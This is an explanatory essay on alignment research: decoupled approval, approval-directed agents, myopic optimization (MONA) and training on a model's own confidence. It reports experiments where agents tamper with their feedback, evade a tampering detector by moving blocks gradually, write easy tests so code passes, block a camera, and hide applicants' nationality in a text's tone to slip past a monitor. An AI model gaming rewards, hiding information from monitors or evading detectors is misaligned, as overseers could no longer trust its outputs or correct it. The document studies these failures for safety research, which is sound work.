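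If the rater scored each proposed action before the agent took it, the action couldn't affect its own score. That would mean stopping for her at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, get a similar effect without the wait. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
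2. It takes the first action.
3. It asks the rater how much she approves of the second action, called the query, in the situation the agent was in before it acted.
4. It receives her score, which the action it took may have distorted.
5. It makes the *query* more or less likely in future, depending on that score.

The agent only tries to choose the action with the highest approval now. It doesn't plan ahead for later approval, because the rater is supposed to consider the action's long-term consequences.

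Suppose a model can either report plainly or flatter its rater. She would give the plain report 0.6 and the flattery 0.2, but flattery also puts her in a good mood, which adds 1 to any score she gives at that moment. The model currently does each half the time.

| | Plain report | Flattery | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when she rates the action taken | 0.6 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | Flattery |
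| Average score when she rates an independent query | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | Plain report |

With independent queries, her good mood raises the scores of both options equally, so the original gap of 0.4 remains. The proof for REINFORCE-type methods follows the same reasoning. The distorted score is δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is her true approval of query k and c is the distortion. The expected update is the one δ would have produced plus an extra term, which is the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. The two averages separate because the agent draws the actions independently. The extra term is zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log π(k) zero.

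Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its feedback by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
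| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient / Q-learning) | 18% / 26% | 13.4 / 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient / Q-learning) | 6% / 12% | 13.7 / 11.9 |
| Trained on true rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions, which leaves the agent no reason to seek out the blocks. The agent still used blocks that were in its way, and decoupling reduced this further. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and evaded detection in 46% of episodes.

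In this experiment, a program trained on the true rewards gave the approval. The agents took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Human raters would also have to judge actions without ever seeing the results, which is harder than judging what happened. Most of the experiment's results are averages of only two training runs.

The guarantee also assumes that a distortion adds the same amount to the score for every query. A good mood may come close to this, but a change of mind doesn't. Suppose flattery convinces the rater that flattery is good, so that it adds 1 only to her scores for flattery. Flattery's average score when queried is then 0.2 plus the probability that the model has just flattered her. If the model flatters her 10% of the time, the average is 0.3, and training still favours the plain report. At 50%, the average is 0.7, and training favours flattery. In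 this example, a model that starts out flattering its rater more than 40% of the time will learn to do it more. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They suspect that the method can withstand these actions while they are rare, as it does here, but they haven't proved it in general.

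## Rating actions instead of outcomes

In 2014 Christiano proposed an agent that pursues no outcome of its own and relies on somebody's approval of each action. He called it approval-directed. At every step, the agent:

1. estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action if he considered it at length
2. takes the action with the highest expected rating

The overseer is the person whose approval counts. In Christiano's version, the agent estimates how the overseer would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the present situation and had a few hours to think.

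An approval-directed chess program plays the move its overseer would think best, which may not be the best move. It acts on an idea only if the idea looks good to both the program and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how well it plays. If a beginner oversees a strong program, it plays moves that a beginner would approve of after a few hours' thought. A weak program plays weak moves even with a grandmaster as overseer, because it can't predict which moves the grandmaster would favour.

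Christiano accepted this limit because actions are easier to judge than outcomes. Someone who rates outcomes may have to evaluate the whole future, but someone who rates an action needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes and the agent chooses one. The overseer would have to find out which box holds the diamond to reward the right outcome, but can rate the choice by working out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence.

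### A bridge that may collapse

The ratings need a scale because the agent is uncertain about what the overseer will say. In Christiano's example, an agent considers driving across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If he gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent drives across. The table compares this with a finer scale, using invented ratings for a detour:

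| Action and type of rating | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, all-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Detour, all-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Cross, finer scale | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Detour, finer scale | 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 |

All-or-nothing ratings show the agent which action is most likely to be best, but not how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agent can cross a bridge that might collapse or take a detour. If the overseer rates actions on a finer scale, an unnecessary detour scores almost as well as crossing safely, so the agent takes the detour. The overseer could also rate the agent by what it knew, and give it a low rating for crossing even if the bridge holds. To do that, he has to understand which possibilities the agent was considering.

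### Whether mistakes stay small

Christiano claims that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent does careless work and somebody notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. An approval-directed agent will switch itself off if its overseer would rate that more highly, even if it could be more useful by continuing to run. It will accept a new design or a new overseer for the same reason.

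This argument is convincing when the overseer is merely lazy. It is less convincing when he consistently overrates something harmful, because the agent will then do the harmful thing and he may not notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers approved of more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they made no less effort.

Christiano describes an exception in which the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer, one that is capable and has its own aims. This overseer would approve of actions that look reasonable to the real overseer, who would otherwise find the bug and fix it. Christiano thought a failed attempt to specify a person would be unlikely to pick out another capable mind.

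### Approving each step of the calculation

To predict whether the overseer would approve of an action, the agent has to decide which calculations to do. If it chooses them because they lead to accurate predictions, it is still pursuing a goal, though only internally. Christiano's solution is to have the agent choose each calculation because the overseer would rate that choice highly. But predicting that rating takes another calculation, which would need approval too.

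Christiano answers that the series stops at the level where the agent just follows instructions. A program moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is the next line of code. The overseer may have approved of the code, or of a rule of thumb the agent uses, but the agent doesn't check for approval each time. The series also stops for agents that pursue goals, since they don't check whether each movement of data serves the goal.

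This resolves the regress. When "good" meant "judged good by me", each substitution led back to the same unanswered question. Here the series ends in code that runs without any further judgment, and someone other than the agent sets the standard. But approval doesn't directly control this bottom layer. In a neural network, training produces it, and it may contain habits that the overseer would have rejected if he had seen them.

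### Ratings that depend on the agent's own prediction

A second circularity arises when the agent learns about approval from examples. In one of Christiano's designs, the overseer can at any time rate any earlier action, including one the agent didn't take. The agent takes the action it expects to be rated highest. But the overseer's later ratings depend on what happens in the meantime, which depends on what the agent does now, so the agent must predict its own choice to predict the ratings.

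Suppose an agent can lay out a report in style A or style B. The overseer gets used to whichever style he sees, and later rates it 0.8 and the other 0.5. If the agent expects to use A, it predicts a higher rating for A and so uses A, and the same holds for B. Either expectation comes true, so there are two fixed points, and the ratings don't settle which style is better. If the overseer instead tires of the style he sees and comes to prefer the other, no definite prediction comes true, because an agent that expects to use A will choose B, and vice versa.

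Christiano mentions this dependence only in passing. He says the agent makes no effort to manipulate the ratings, which he considers a large improvement on maximising future reward, but he wouldn't use the design where the stakes are high. The example supports his claim about manipulation. An agent that expects to use A predicts a rating of only 0.5 for B and doesn't switch, even if the overseer would come to rate B at 0.9 once he was used to it. The agent's starting expectation still determines the result.

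Christiano's later design removes most of the problem. The agent usually acts without review, but occasionally the system holds an action back and sends the overseer a description of it to score. The agent chooses the action that would score highest if the overseer reviewed it. An action held for review can't affect its own score, but earlier actions may have changed what the overseer approves of, and the description might be misleading. Christiano lets the overseer consult other AI systems, including one that looks for faults in the proposed action, but he concedes that this wouldn't help against a threat to the overseer or an attack on the computer that records the scores.

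### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares approval direction with current-utility evaluation, which removes an agent's motive to edit its own utility function. Demski calls that motive the easy problem of wireheading.

The hard problem remains if the function refers to how much a human likes the result, because the agent can then gain by manipulating the human. Approval direction applies the earlier solution to the human by having her judge the plan now, before anyone has manipulated her. She would normally reject a plan to brainwash her.

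The two solutions are less alike in practice, because a utility function is a program that can score any number of plans and a person can't. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, notes that a man going about his day considers several plans a second. Capable AI systems doing a useful amount of work would need billions or trillions of judgements, so their designers have to replace the human rater with a learned model of that rater.

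Demski first questions whether anyone can trust that model. The agent follows the model wherever it differs from the person, and extra training examples may not reveal the difference. Demski shows why with a system that learns to build bridges from examples people have labelled. The system judges its own model of the physical world instead of its camera images, so it won't accept a video of a bridge. But "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit the labels at least as well as "bridge-building". More examples don't help, because people label those too.

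A model of an overseer could make the same mistake, learning which actions led someone to enter a high score instead of which actions the overseer would approve of. Demski tentatively suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases in worlds where nobody is labelling anything, because the two interpretations give different answers there. People would first have to understand these cases, and the system's model of the world may be hard to explain to them.

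His second difficulty is that a system that plans ahead has an obvious advantage over one that chooses single actions by approval. The limit on competence also becomes tighter when the agent uses the model of the human to plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new technology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The model of the human can't rate this plan, because the human doesn't know what the words mean. A commenter on his post proposes rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human can follow. That might work for ideas the AI built from simpler ones, but every explanation takes time that a competing system wouldn't spend.

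### Pride as a human example

Christiano developed methods for training approval-directed agents in which people and AI systems together train slightly stronger successors. Byrnes rejects these methods, but he thinks people sometimes behave the way Christiano wanted such agents to behave. The earlier conjecture, that people feel pride when they imagine the approval of those they admire, relies on a built-in reward that Byrnes named "Approval Reward" in 2025.

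In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's praise and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but while planning it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled. The plan therefore feels bad, and Alex drops it unless some other motive is stronger. This depends on what Alex believes about Hugh, who may be less honest than Alex thinks.

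If Byrnes is right about the brain, an imagined judge can influence a capable planner without giving it a motive to fool the real judge. Wei Dai asked in the comments what would correct imagined approval that had drifted away from what is actually good, and this remains unclear. Alex can at least talk to Hugh, but people also take pride in the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters, whom they can't talk to.

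Dai also questioned how much the human example proves. People who work on philosophy or long-term strategy seem mainly to want the approval of living people. The most capable people may prefer mathematics because others can check the results. If so, the limit on competence affects humans too.

Byrnes replied that he had no plan for building safe AI and was collecting case studies. If a few people sometimes act from pride when they are sure nobody will find out, then brains can do this, and he can study how. He compared this to how the Wright brothers learned from birds without copying them. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't answer Dai's question.

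Another commenter asked what would happen if an AI took pride in the approval of other copies of itself. This would be close to approving of itself, because its standard would come from minds that started with the same preferences, and they could all drift together.

Byrnes answers "I don't know!" when asked what the analogy implies for a path to safe AI. He has strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in a highly capable system, but no proof that it can't. One worry he shares is that an AI might be able to edit its own mind and fool everyone around it, which people can't easily do.

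### Searching for the grader's mistakes

Turner has a more general objection to approval-directed agents. Even if an agent can't change its grader, the part of it that scores plans, it can look for plans that the grader already overrates. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one. If the grader wrongly gives top marks to one plan in 1,000, an agent that considers 10 random plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. The chance is 63% with 1,000 plans and nearly 100% with 10,000.

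Turner expects a trained agent to do worse than this because it won't search at random. Training affects which plans an agent thinks of as well as how it scores them. An agent that values diamonds gets practice in thinking about diamonds, while one that values a high score from a diamond grader gets practice in thinking about the grader, and might think of studying how the grader works. Turner puts approval-directed agents in the second group, and would rather build agents that value the intended goal itself.

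Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded, because an agent that values diamonds still has to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce, and a plan can exploit errors in that prediction too. A grader with time to think about a plan might also notice the trick and give the plan a low score. So Shah thought the argument depended on how bad graders are at spotting such plans. He also asked how designers would instil the right values. A child who is meant to value hard work may come to value difficulty instead, and enrol in ever harder courses while getting worse grades.

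Shah seems right that every planner is vulnerable to errors in whatever it uses to choose plans. But Turner's point about practice still applies when training rewards the verdict itself. The experiments in which models learned to write more convincing wrong answers are some evidence for his point.

Christiano replies to such objections that an agent can be approval-directed internally, choosing its own thoughts by approval. The overseer wouldn't approve of a search for his mistakes, so the agent wouldn't look for plans he overrates, though it might still come across one by accident.

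This works only if somebody can see the agent's internal steps and give feedback on them. Training usually adjusts a neural network in whatever direction improves its output, which puts no separate pressure on how the network reaches that output. Christiano later listed this as an open problem. His reply therefore describes an agent that Turner's objection would not apply to, but it doesn't explain how to train one.

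### Training one step at a time

A more limited proposal leaves the agent's thoughts alone and changes which rewards train each action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected total of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with a judgement, and favours the action with the highest

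immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later.

The agent trains on this sum alone, and nothing it earns afterwards counts towards the action.

In the three-state example, rewarding an agent for someone's estimate of its future prospects made it stay at the instrumental goal to keep collecting approval, instead of moving on. A short-sighted agent avoids this mistake because it doesn't add up future approval. It compares the value of staying, 942, with the value of moving on, 972, and moves on. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's estimate is the true value of the next state under the best policy, and that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the estimate is the value under that expert's policy.

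MONA targets plans in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that no single step would earn. The agent has no incentive to take the first step of such a plan, because the later reward doesn't count toward that step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, giving both the same rewards:

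| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that has to pass them | Correct but very easy tests, with code that passes them and often fails the real problem | Code with a lower measured reward that does better on separate, thorough tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hiding the nationality in the tone of the text | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
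| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, which ends the task when it sees a box go in | Blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in | Pushing one box in |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the programming task, a second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Suppose, using invented figures, that thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.1, and that the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. The total reward is then 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with easy ones, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on only the 0.1 that either kind earns, so the model has no reason to switch to easy tests, but also none to prefer thorough ones.

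The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because without this instruction it was too good for training to improve. They ran each method with ten random seeds and think the instruction may have affected what the model explored.

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, yet a monitoring program found almost no mention of nationality. The rewritten text described a very low ratio of debt to income for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, but stressed how little income was left over for an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary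 model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

The researchers once mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information. They suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The task is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor causes one.

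*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for a neural-network agent on the box task, which used a small grid, from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The approval came from a policy that already solved the task honestly, which is more help than an overseer could normally give. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate in a simpler version without a neural network, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed, which made cheating more likely.

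The MONA paper also includes an auction task in which ordinary training was expected to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders explored collusion but never settled on it, so the task couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

### What MONA gives up

In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. In Go, this is only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a plan that nobody understands could be a discovery or a way of cheating, and people may not be able to tell which.

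Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose cheating escapes detection. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most cheating and correct it. Undetected cheating also makes the method hard to justify to a developer, who sees the measured reward fall, as it did in the programming task, but can see the benefit only with a better test than the one used in training.

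MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat over several steps, since the model might do so because of habits or aims it acquired elsewhere. A shorter horizon doesn't always lower the reward. In a small constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The result depends heavily on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources, roughly from safest to least safe:

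| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Rules out plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rules out plans whose value she can't see |
| A stronger predictor does this for her, such as a betting market | It may foresee the high reward from cheating and count it as success |
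| She finishes the task, and her result becomes the approval | The agent can steer her into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Cheating that works in the simulator pays again |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

A version of the fourth source was tested on the loan task, with a frozen model making the final decision. The cheating returned because the agent learned to convey the nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its text. So freezing the other party doesn't help if approval depends on what that party goes on to do. Approval has to come from a judgement made before anyone sees the result. Decoupled approval, by contrast, concerns which action the rater scores.

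In the box task, Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from two trained classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the agent received the difference. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to cheat, so the zero may reflect incompetence. Longer training might produce a capable agent, or one that finds the classifiers' mistakes.

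## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

In Heath's box experiment, the approval came from classifiers that somebody had to train. Computing a reward from the model alone takes much less work. A program can use the probability the model assigned to its own response, or have the model solve the same problem several times and reward the answer it gives most often. These rewards are called intrinsic because they use only the model's outputs or probabilities.

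Most of the experiments use maths problems, where a program can easily tell whether two final answers match. Voting on summaries would be harder, since two good summaries are rarely identical.

### Five measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and chooses one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five intrinsic rewards. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program normally checks each answer. In the formulas, *n* is the number of tokens in a response, π_t is the list of probabilities at step *t*, and p_t is the probability of the token the model chose.

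| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N responses, otherwise 0 | Agreeing with the other responses |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | Probabilities far from equal at each step |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(π_t) | Few plausible tokens at each step |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) Σ log p_t | Tokens that the model found likely, on average |
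| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n | A response that is likely as a whole |

H is the entropy, −Σ π log π, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token. U gives every token the same probability, and KL(U ‖ π) measures how far π is from U.

Suppose a model has only two possible tokens to choose from. If it gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.67 and the self-certainty is 0.02. At 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33 and the self-certainty rises to 0.51. A reward for low entropy and a reward for high self-certainty would both go up, although nobody has checked which token is right.

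### What the reward can convey

In the earlier example, a rater's comparison conveyed about 0.16 bits about which summary was better. An intrinsic reward conveys nothing of this kind. It depends only on the prompt, the model and chance, so someone who knew the prompt and the model would learn nothing about the correct answer from hearing the reward. If R is the reward, Y the correct answer, x the prompt and θ the model:

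I(R; Y | x, θ) = 0

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training can't create information the model doesn't already have, which follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

If somebody replaced the answer key with false answers before training, a model rewarded for matching the key would learn something different, but a model rewarded for its own confidence would train in exactly the same way, given the same random draws. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that the key has no effect when rewards are assigned by coin toss. They pair two runs with the same draws and note that neither uses the key. The same reasoning applies to rewards based on majority votes or confidence scores.

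It applies only if the designers don't use the answer key elsewhere. If they stop training when test accuracy peaks, or train the model ten times and keep the best result, the correct answers have influenced the model.

An intrinsic reward can still correlate with correctness, because a model that is usually right when it is confident will earn more for right answers than for wrong ones. But the model's confidence was already a guide to correctness before training on this reward began.

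Mao and colleagues add a caveat about maths. The question determines the answer, so in the strict sense a model that has read the question already has all the information. It may lack the ability to work the answer out, but training can make that easier. The information argument therefore allows for improvement, but it rules out using the reward to learn a fact that the model and prompt don't contain, such as whether a summary matches an article the model hasn't seen.

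### Giving the favoured answer more often

Huang and colleagues note that language models often judge responses better than they produce them. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard because the number of possible responses grows so fast with length. A model may therefore assign a high probability to a good response without usually writing it. They use the term *sharpening* for training that moves a model towards the responses it is most certain of.

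They first tested the idea without training. For seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 responses to each prompt and kept the one the model found most probable. This often did better than the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at each step. For one small model, correct answers to maths problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Training a model on the selected responses gives some of the same benefit without drawing 50 responses each time. In their analysis, this training works if the starting model already gives good responses often enough. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores other responses can work when good responses are rarer.

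To see what the training does, suppose a model answers a problem with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. The majority vote gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With a drift penalty of strength β = 1, the best policy again multiplies each probability by e raised to the reward and then rescales:

- A: 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63
- B: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Dividing by the total, 2.03, gives 80% for A and 20% for B. The next round starts from these figures.

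| Round | Accuracy if A is correct | Accuracy if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

The rewards and updates are the same in both columns. The model becomes surer of A either way.

Average accuracy can rise even as the model gets worse on problems where its favoured answer is wrong. Suppose a test has 100 problems like this one, and the favoured answer is correct on 70 of them. Accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% and reaches 69% after three rounds, but on the other 30 problems the model's success rate falls from 40% to 3%. If the favoured answer is correct on only 40 of the 100 problems, the same training lowers accuracy from 48% to 41%.

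A model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward, whatever that answer is. The objective therefore has many solutions, and the model's starting preference determines which one it reaches, as it did for the agent in the two rooms.

Freezing the judge slows this down. Huang and colleagues always compute confidence from the starting model. If the reward is the logarithm of the response's probability under that model and β = 1, the update squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A rises from 60% to 69%, and training stops there. If the designers instead recompute the reward from the latest model each round, and measure drift from that model too, A rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Even with a frozen judge, A still gets a higher reward than B when B is correct.

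### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that training on majority votes leads to certainty under certain conditions. Let *p* be the share of a model's responses that give the most common answer. The best policy for the current reward would raise it to:

p\* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the calculation from the example. Real training takes only one step towards p\* before the model votes again. The theorem makes two assumptions:

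- The most common answer stays the same in every round.
- Every step raises *p*. The proof in the appendix needs more than this, namely that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p\*. Otherwise *p* could keep rising but level off at, say, 80%.

Then *p* converges to 1. The responses that reach the favoured answer keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model. If every update reaches its target, the gap between *p* and 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. With β = 1 this factor is 0.37, and the gaps of 20%, 8% and 3% in the table already shrink at close to that rate.

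The first assumption is reasonable when the model votes many times on each problem, but less safe with the 8 responses per problem that He and colleagues use in most of their experiments. If the model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, B wins an 8-response vote outright about 17% of the time. He and colleagues checked both assumptions on four problems with 1,024 responses each. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share started between 6% and 16% and rose above 98% within 50 steps.

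The theorem covers only majority voting. For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof and say that a rigorous one would need further conditions. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because a response can score high when the model's probabilities are lopsided, even if the response itself is unlikely. The paper's broader claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the starting model therefore rests largely on experiments.

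### Rise, fall and collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had already examined this kind of reward hacking in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

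Bad settings don't seem to cause the collapse. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the drift penalty and the number of responses per problem, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. A drift penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

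The five rewards failed in different ways:

- **Slow decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty held up best and didn't collapse during one pass through the data.
- **Brevity.** The probability reward multiplies one number below 1 for each token, so short responses earn more. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003. The trained model became confident and far too brief.
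- **Repetition.** The two entropy rewards take an average over tokens, which a model can improve with predictable padding. Suppose 10 tokens of real reasoning have an average log probability of −0.5. Adding 90 repeated tokens at −0.01 each brings the average up to −0.06.

The brevity and repetition come from flaws in how the formulas measure confidence, not from which answer the model favours. Averaging over length would probably fix the brevity, according to He and colleagues, but it wouldn't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

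To separate the two, they also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the model's most common answer was wrong, but the response it was most confident in was usually right. So when the two differ, training with this reward favors the model's most confident answer over its most common one.

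### Improving by training on wrong answers

The model stayed stable through 600 steps of majority-vote training on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They suggest that a small set makes the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the model trained on 32 problems had drifted only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

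This makes the method attractive for test-time training, where a model trains on the problems it has to solve, without seeing the answers. On a test of 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then stayed level, and it also improved on a separate test.

They then tried a harder case, using 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. In a few early training steps, the most common answer was right on one or two problems, and after 100 steps it was right on none. The model was rewarded almost entirely for wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other sets of problems improved.

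To explain this, He and colleagues suppose that sharpening on one problem carries over to others. The model learns to commit to its favoured answers in general, and those answers are correct on many other problems. In the example with 100 problems, this would raise accuracy from 54% towards 70% even if all the training problems came from outside the 100 and had wrong votes.

A smaller experiment fits this account. The model was trained separately on each of six problems where its most confident response was mostly wrong, then tested on two others. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already favored the right answer. The experiment shows that sharpening can spread to other problems, but not how often it helps.

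A simpler possible explanation is that the model learns the expected output format. He et al. cite work that attributes the early gains from intrinsic rewards to such learning. A model can learn where to put its final answer even from a problem it gets wrong. The experiment on wrong votes doesn't distinguish this from greater decisiveness, and both may contribute.

In either case, the improvement is on problems outside the training set. On the 32 training problems, the model became more certain of its mistakes. This matters for test-time training, where the training problems are the ones somebody wants solved. The method may make a particular wrong answer permanent even if it doesn't lower the average score.

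### Using the collapse as a measurement

Some models last much longer than others under this training. A Llama base model failed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions stayed stable throughout. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters collapsed sooner than the one with 1.7 billion, so larger models weren't more stable.

He and colleagues propose using a model's time to collapse as a predictor of how much it would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. They track reward accuracy, the share of responses that would get the same reward from the vote and the answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, each response earns 1 from the vote and 0 from the key, so reward accuracy is 0. The *model collapse step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%.

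Across seven models, those that collapsed later when rewarded for their own confidence tended to gain more from ordinary training. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than a common alternative, which compares how many problems the model solves in 256 attempts with how many it solves in one. Finding that step also takes an estimated 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the ordinary training.

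Seven models and one test are limited evidence for a general predictor. He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing votes with the answer key. A designer without a key would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. The player may have to try several combinations to find 3 × 5 + 9, but can check it with a quick calculation.

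He and colleagues had two small Qwen models propose solutions to such puzzles and then judge them by answering true or false to a list of checks, with the verdict serving as the reward. Both models became more accurate than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable because the model found solutions that its own checks wrongly accepted, but the verdicts recovered and true performance kept rising. A version of the smaller model that had been trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to above 80%. Training this version worked with either of two checking prompts, while training the base version worked with only one.

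They class this as an external reward, alongside running a program's tests or having software verify a proof. I don't think that is quite right, because here the model does the checking. The verdict depends only on the model, the prompt and chance, so the information argument applies to it as much as to a vote. Self-verification helps because the model can do the sum more reliably than it can find the solution. But training can make the model's checking worse, whereas a calculator would stay reliable. The result is also weak evidence about tasks such as summarising, where checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work.

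### Random rewards as a control

One result from He and colleagues seems to go beyond sharpening. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models by majority vote on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Before training, the larger model's most common answer among 1,024 responses was correct 50.8% of the time. After training, a single response was correct 68.1% of the time. For the smaller model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

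In the worked example, accuracy can never exceed the share of problems where the favoured answer starts out correct. In this comparison, it did, so the favoured answer to some problems must have changed during training, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. He and colleagues conclude that the training really improved the models' abilities. This is consistent with the information argument, since a model can get better at working out answers. But the comparison has no control to show how much the votes contributed.

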